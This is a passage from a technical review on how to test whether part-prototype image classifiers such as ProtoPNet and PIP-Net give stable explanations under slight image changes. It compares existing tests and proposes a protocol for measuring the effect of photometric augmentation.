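The original ProtoPNet and ProtoPool were trained with only geometric augmentation, such as rotation. Schlinge and colleagues added photometric augmentation to improve continuity, following the advice of Nauta and Seifert, but trained no version without it. ProtoPNet's top scores changed by 16.9% on CUB, and the published results don't show how much they would have changed without the photometric augmentation.

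The results do show that photometric augmentation was not enough to make ProtoPNet or ProtoPool nearly as stable as PIP-Net in this set-up. However, the researchers describe the training changes only as geometric and photometric. Noise, compression and blur are neither, so the networks may not have seen three of the test's seven perturbations during training.

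## How the tests differ, and how to design one

None of the tests so far shows how much photometric augmentation steadies a part-prototype network's explanations. Researchers designed them for different purposes, and each leaves out something that such a study would need:

| Test | Perturbation | Random or worst-case | What it measures | Part labels needed | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
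| Hoffmann and colleagues, compression | JPEG at quality 20, present or removed | Fixed | Scores and ranks of the top prototypes | No | Networks with ordinary training |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, noise | Noise of at most 8 levels | Worst-case | Location of the best match | No | Ordinary camera noise |
| Rymarczyk and colleagues, ProtoPShare | Brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, perspective | Random | Accuracy | No | The explanation |
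| Nauta, Jutte and colleagues | Contrast, saturation, hue, shape, texture | Mostly fixed | Similarity score | No | Location of the match |
| Huang and colleagues | Noise on the whole picture | Both | Body parts near the best match | Yes | Strength of the match |
| Sacha and colleagues | Noise outside the rectangle | Worst-case | Rectangle, score, rank, accuracy | No | Changes inside the rectangle |
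| Monke and colleagues | Noise on the whole input | Random | Distance between nearest prototypes | No | Location, and all other prototypes |
| Schlinge and colleagues | Seven changes at once | Fixed settings, random noise | Similarity maps, ranks, class totals | No | The effect of each change, and the drawing |

The stability score needs part labels, so it can be used on only a few datasets. Carretero and colleagues report it only for CUB and warn against generalising from a single benchmark. *Tell me why* adapts it to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with exact part positions. On datasets without part labels, a test can still record how many cells the best match moves.

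### One perturbation at a time, or all together

Testing one perturbation at a time shows which one harms the model. *Deep Prototypical-Parts Ease Morphological Kidney Stone Identification* (2023) did this for ProtoPNets that classify kidney stones. Hue changes lowered accuracy the most on average, while moderate changes in brightness and saturation did little harm. A hospital could therefore decide to check the colour calibration of its cameras first.

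Testing several image changes together is closer to real use than testing each alone, and their combined effect may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a brightness change alone lowers the score of a woodpecker's head by 5% and a hue change alone lowers it by 10%. If both together lower it by 30%, testing them separately would underestimate how much the score can fall.

Running both kinds of test is therefore best. If the combination does much more harm than the separate results suggest, the next tests should leave out one perturbation at a time. With seven perturbations, this takes seven more runs. If leaving out the noise reduces the loss from 30% to 12% and leaving out anything else barely helps, the noise is the main cause.

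### The order of the changes

When a test combines perturbations, their order can change how strong each one is. For example, a 3 × 3 averaging blur cuts the standard deviation of independent noise to a third, but only if the blur is applied after the noise. The type of blur also matters: a common version that weights the central pixel 4/16, its direct neighbours 2/16 each and the corners 1/16 each cuts the standard deviation to 37.5% of its original value.

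To imitate a camera, the test should first change the brightness, as different lighting would, then add lens blur, sensor noise, the software's contrast and colour adjustments, and finally compression.

Resizing belongs in this order too. Halving a picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels also halves any independent noise already in the picture. Adding the noise after resizing avoids this.

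Saving the pictures can add a perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored their corrupted ImageNet pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files, so their pictures with Gaussian noise also contain slight compression. This hardly matters when testing accuracy under heavy noise, but in a continuity test it would make the effects of noise and compression harder to separate. Keeping the perturbed pictures in memory or saving them in a lossless format avoids the added compression.

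### Several strengths instead of one

With only one strength, the choice of that strength can decide which network looks better. One network might be steadier under faint noise and another under heavy noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore apply each of their 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. They combine the levels into one number per corruption:

corruption error = sum of the network's error rates at levels 1 to 5 ÷ the same sum for AlexNet.

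AlexNet, an older network, serves as the reference. Dividing by its errors stops difficult corruptions, such as fog, from dominating the average over all 15 corruptions. A continuity test can use the same formula, replacing the error rate with the change in similarity scores and AlexNet with an ordinary ProtoPNet.

But the upper levels of the original scheme are too strong for testing continuity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer an image network's internal representations, leaves out level 5 because the object is often no longer recognisable. The accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image model, already dropped noticeably at level 3 of Gaussian noise.

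Continuity concerns slight changes, so most of the levels should be weak. One reasonable choice is to start with changes that are almost invisible and roughly double most of them at each level:

| Perturbation | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast or saturation | 3% | 6% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Hue, as a fraction of a full turn | 0.0125 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
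| Noise, standard deviation in levels out of 255 | 3 | 6 | 13 | 26 | 51 |
| JPEG quality | 98 | 95 | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| Gaussian blur, standard deviation in pixels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Level 3 is close to QuanProto's settings, assuming the most likely reading of its hue and noise values. Level 5 includes the compression used in the 2021 experiment. It also includes the noise used in Huang and colleagues' stability score, if their pixel values run from 0 to 1. To find out which levels make only slight changes for a particular dataset, a tester could show people some of the picture pairs and ask whether they notice a difference.

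For brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, half of the pictures should get an increase and the other half a decrease. Every network should receive the same perturbed pictures, including the same random noise, so that differences in the results come from the networks.

Hendrycks and Dietterich's other benchmark uses sequences of more than 30 pictures that begin with the original and change a little at each step. Its main measure, the *flip probability*, is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. For a sequence that gradually rescales the picture, a ResNet-18's predicted class changed at 15.6% of the steps.

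For explanations, it is better to compare every picture in such a sequence with the original. If the top prototype changes once in 30 steps and never changes back, the flip probability is only 3%, but from then on the user sees a different main reason than for the original picture.

### Which pictures to count

The explanation measures should include only pictures whose predicted class stays the same when the image is altered, as in Nauta and Seifert's description of continuity. The prediction does not have to be correct, because the explanation of a wrong answer should also remain stable under a slight change.

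This restriction can favour the less reliable network. Suppose a perturbation leaves the predicted class unchanged for 95% of the pictures in one network and 60% in another. The remaining 60% are probably the pictures that the second network finds easiest, so their explanations may be unusually stable. Two precautions help:

- State the share of dropped pictures for each perturbation and level, next to the results for the explanation.
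- When comparing two networks, also give the results for the pictures on which both kept their answers.

A sharp fall in the probability of the predicted class may also justify a different explanation, so testers can report separate results for pictures where that probability changed by less than, say, five percentage points.

### Controls against explanations that never change

A network that gives every picture the same explanation would get a perfect continuity score. A continuity test therefore needs a second test, which checks that different pictures get different explanations.

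QuanProto contains several measures of how much prototypes differ, but one of them doesn't work as a control here. For each prototype, Schlinge and colleagues sort its scores on all the test pictures into ten bins and calculate the entropy, which is low if most of the scores fall into a few bins. They treat low entropy as good because a useful prototype should score highly on a few pictures and near zero on the rest. But a prototype with the same score on every picture has all its scores in one bin, so its entropy is zero, the best possible value.

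As a better control, Nauta and Seifert suggest training a simple separate classifier to predict the class from the prototypes' similarity scores alone. If the scores are the same for every picture, this classifier's accuracy would be no better than chance, which is about 0.5% on CUB. If a network's explanations became more stable while this accuracy fell, the network may have lost information that distinguishes the species.

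*Prototype Transformer* (2026) tests a prototype-based language model on 3,500 pairs of sentences that differ only in harmless ways, such as synonyms, typos and contractions, and separately on changes that alter the meaning. Mamba, a model without prototypes, was the most stable under the harmless changes, but the prototype model responded more reliably when the meaning changed. A test with only harmless changes would not have shown the prototype model's advantage.

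For birds, removing or replacing a part is the equivalent of a change in meaning. If someone covers the woodpecker's head, the head prototype should lose its match. Visible colour changes are less suitable, because whether a prototype should respond to them depends on what it represents.

### Another photograph as a yardstick

A 10% change in the similarity scores is hard to judge without a baseline. A natural baseline is the difference in scores between two photographs of the same species, since brightening a photograph slightly should change the explanation less than switching to a different bird in a different pose.

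Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Semantic Continuity for Deep Learning Models*, made this comparison for the outputs of an ordinary ResNet-50. They slightly changed the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of an ImageNet picture and calculated the squared distance between the class totals before and after. They easily found altered copies that were further from the original than another photograph of the same class. The study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because they searched for such cases and give no rate for randomly chosen pairs.

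Wu and colleagues then added the squared distance to the training loss, much as PIP-Net's alignment loss rewards agreement between views. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, this reduced the distances for all four kinds of change and hardly affected accuracy, which was 67.01% with the penalty and 66.99% without it. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 73.42% to 72.01%.

They also checked whether the network had simply become less sensitive to everything. When they cut pictures into blocks and shuffled them, the network with the penalty lost accuracy faster than the ordinary one. This suggests it relied more on the arrangement of the object and less on texture.

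However, part of the reduction in distance could be an effect of scale. Halving all the class totals would divide the squared distance by four without changing the order of the classes. Using the other photograph as the denominator removes this effect:

relative change = average distance between original and perturbed copy ÷ average distance between original and another photograph of the same class.

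The same formula works for explanations if the distance compares similarity scores. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Prototype | Original | Perturbed copy | Another woodpecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Wing | 4.4 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| Belly | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

The perturbed copy's scores differ from the original's by 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9 in total, and the other woodpecker's by 1.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 = 4.5. The relative change is 0.9 ÷ 4.5 = 0.2, so the perturbation changed the explanation a fifth as much as switching to a different bird did. A value near 1 would mean that the perturbation changed the explanation about as much as switching to another photograph of the same species.

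If a network gives every picture the same explanation, both distances are zero and the relative change is undefined, so the fault is obvious. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't alter the relative change, but the formula doesn't fully correct for the difference between ProtoPNet's logarithm and PIP-Net's softmax, because both functions are nonlinear.

CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so a test can average the denominator over the other 28 or so of the same species. This comparison doesn't work for distances on the grid, because the bird is usually in a different place in each photograph. With part labels, a test can compare body parts instead.

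### Comparing sets of prototypes

Users see a short list of prototypes, so a test should also measure how much of the list stays the same. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026) introduces a network that stores features of training pictures in memory and uses the closest ones as prototypes. Its stability test counts how often the best match for a perturbed picture is among the five best matches for the clean picture.

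The test also measures the cosine similarity between the best-matching prototypes before and after the change. On CIFAR-10, the two measures gave very different results:

| Perturbation | New best match among the original five | Cosine similarity of the two best matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.05 to 0.07 | about 20% at 0.05 | about 90% at 0.07 |
| A covered square, 16 to 20 pixels wide | below 20% at 16 | above 90% at 20 |

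The paper concludes that the network usually switches to a neighbouring prototype with a similar meaning. That is possible, but a similarity of 90% is hard to interpret unless we know how similar two randomly chosen prototypes are. In the ProtoPNets that Schlinge and colleagues trained on CUB, almost all prototypes pointed in the same direction, so a switch between any two of them would typically score about 99% or more. A test that uses this measure should therefore also report the average similarity between random pairs of prototypes.

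The top-five check is strict about the best match but ignores the rest of the list. Suppose the prototypes for the original are A, B, C, D and E, and those for the perturbed copy are B, F, G, H and I. The check counts this as a success, although four of the copy's five prototypes are new. Dividing the number of prototypes shared by both lists by the number that appear in either list gives 1 ÷ 9, or about 0.11, which describes the change better than the check does.

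This overlap ignores order. Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure for lists of the five most probable classes takes order into account, and it would work equally well for prototypes. The penalty is 2 points for swapping the first two entries, 1 for replacing the fifth with the sixth, and 12 for reversing all five. Once an entry has left the top five, falling further adds no penalty. That suits an explanation with five rows better than QuanProto's rank change, in which a fall from 5th to 60th place counts as 55. Near-identical prototypes should count as one in both measures, because users can't tell them apart.

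### A protocol for the effect of augmentation

These choices can be combined into an experiment on whether photometric augmentation makes ProtoPNet's explanations more stable.

1. *Train pairs of networks.* Both networks in a pair have the same backbone, the same random start and the same order of training pictures. One gets only geometric augmentation. The other also gets random changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, up to level 3 in the table of strengths. Five pairs make ten networks.
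2. *Choose the settings fairly.* Part of CUB's 5,994 training pictures serves to choose the learning rates and other settings, with the same number of trials for both versions. The test pictures play no part in this, because choosing settings on them would make the results look too good.
3. *Perturb the test pictures.* Each network processes the 5,794 standard test pictures unaltered, and then with each of the seven perturbations at each of the five strengths. That requires 7 × 5 × 5,794 = 202,790 perturbed forward passes per network. At 1,000 pictures a second, they take less than four minutes. Adding the combination of all seven at each strength takes another 28,970.
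4. *Save the results of every pass.* These include the class totals and, for each prototype, the similarity score and the location of the best match. Researchers can then calculate new measures later without running the networks again.
5. *Calculate the measures.* The first is the share of pictures whose predicted class stays the same. For those pictures, the test then measures the relative change in scores, the distance that the best match moves, and the overlap of the top five. Accuracy on clean pictures and the separate classifier that predicts the species from the scores serve as controls.

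The augmented network has seen changes of brightness, contrast, saturation and hue in training, but not noise, compression or blur, so the results for these two groups should stay separate. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions used for testing, because it leads researchers to overestimate robustness. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types. Someone who builds a medical system should still train on the changes expected in the hospital, as Nauta and Seifert advise, but also needs to test on changes left out of training to learn how the system performs under unexpected ones. Levels 4 and 5 are a further check, because they go beyond the strengths used in training.

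The comparison should treat each pair of networks as one observation, because testing on thousands of pictures measures precisely how one trained network behaves but not what another training run would produce. Suppose augmentation reduces the change in scores by 4, 6, 5, 7 and 3 percentage points in the five pairs. The average reduction is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 7.

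The researchers should also decide in advance which results matter most, for example the relative change in scores for each group of perturbations, averaged over levels 1 to 3. With 35 combinations of perturbation and strength and several measures, some differences will look convincing by chance.

### How to read the results

| Perturbations seen in training | Perturbations not seen in training | Controls | Most likely reading |
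|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | Unchanged | Augmentation makes the explanations more stable in general |
| More stable | No difference | Unchanged | The network has learned to tolerate only the changes it was trained on |
| More stable | Less stable | Unchanged | The benefit comes at a cost elsewhere, so the expected use has to decide |
| No difference | More stable | Unchanged | An unexpected result that needs repeating with new training runs |
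| No difference | No difference | Unchanged | Augmentation of this kind and strength does not help |
| Less stable | Any result | Unchanged | Augmentation makes the network rely on weaker or less distinct matches |
| Any result | Any result | Worse | Augmentation has removed useful information, so greater stability is no clear gain |

When a test finds no difference between two networks, a confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.5 points rules out a large effect, but one from −4 to 6 points only means that the experiment was too small. If neither network's explanations change much at any of the first three levels, there is little room for improvement, and the result can't be assumed to hold for less stable networks.

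Measuring the share of unchanged predictions alongside these measurements can show whether augmentation makes predictions more stable without making explanations more stable. Ordinary augmentation could well do this, because no term in ProtoPNet's loss compares the explanations of an image and its altered copy.

In that case, the next experiment should compare two networks trained on the same pairs of altered copies, one with a term like PIP-Net's alignment loss and one without. If only the network with the term becomes more stable, the improvement comes from rewarding agreement rather than from training on more altered images.
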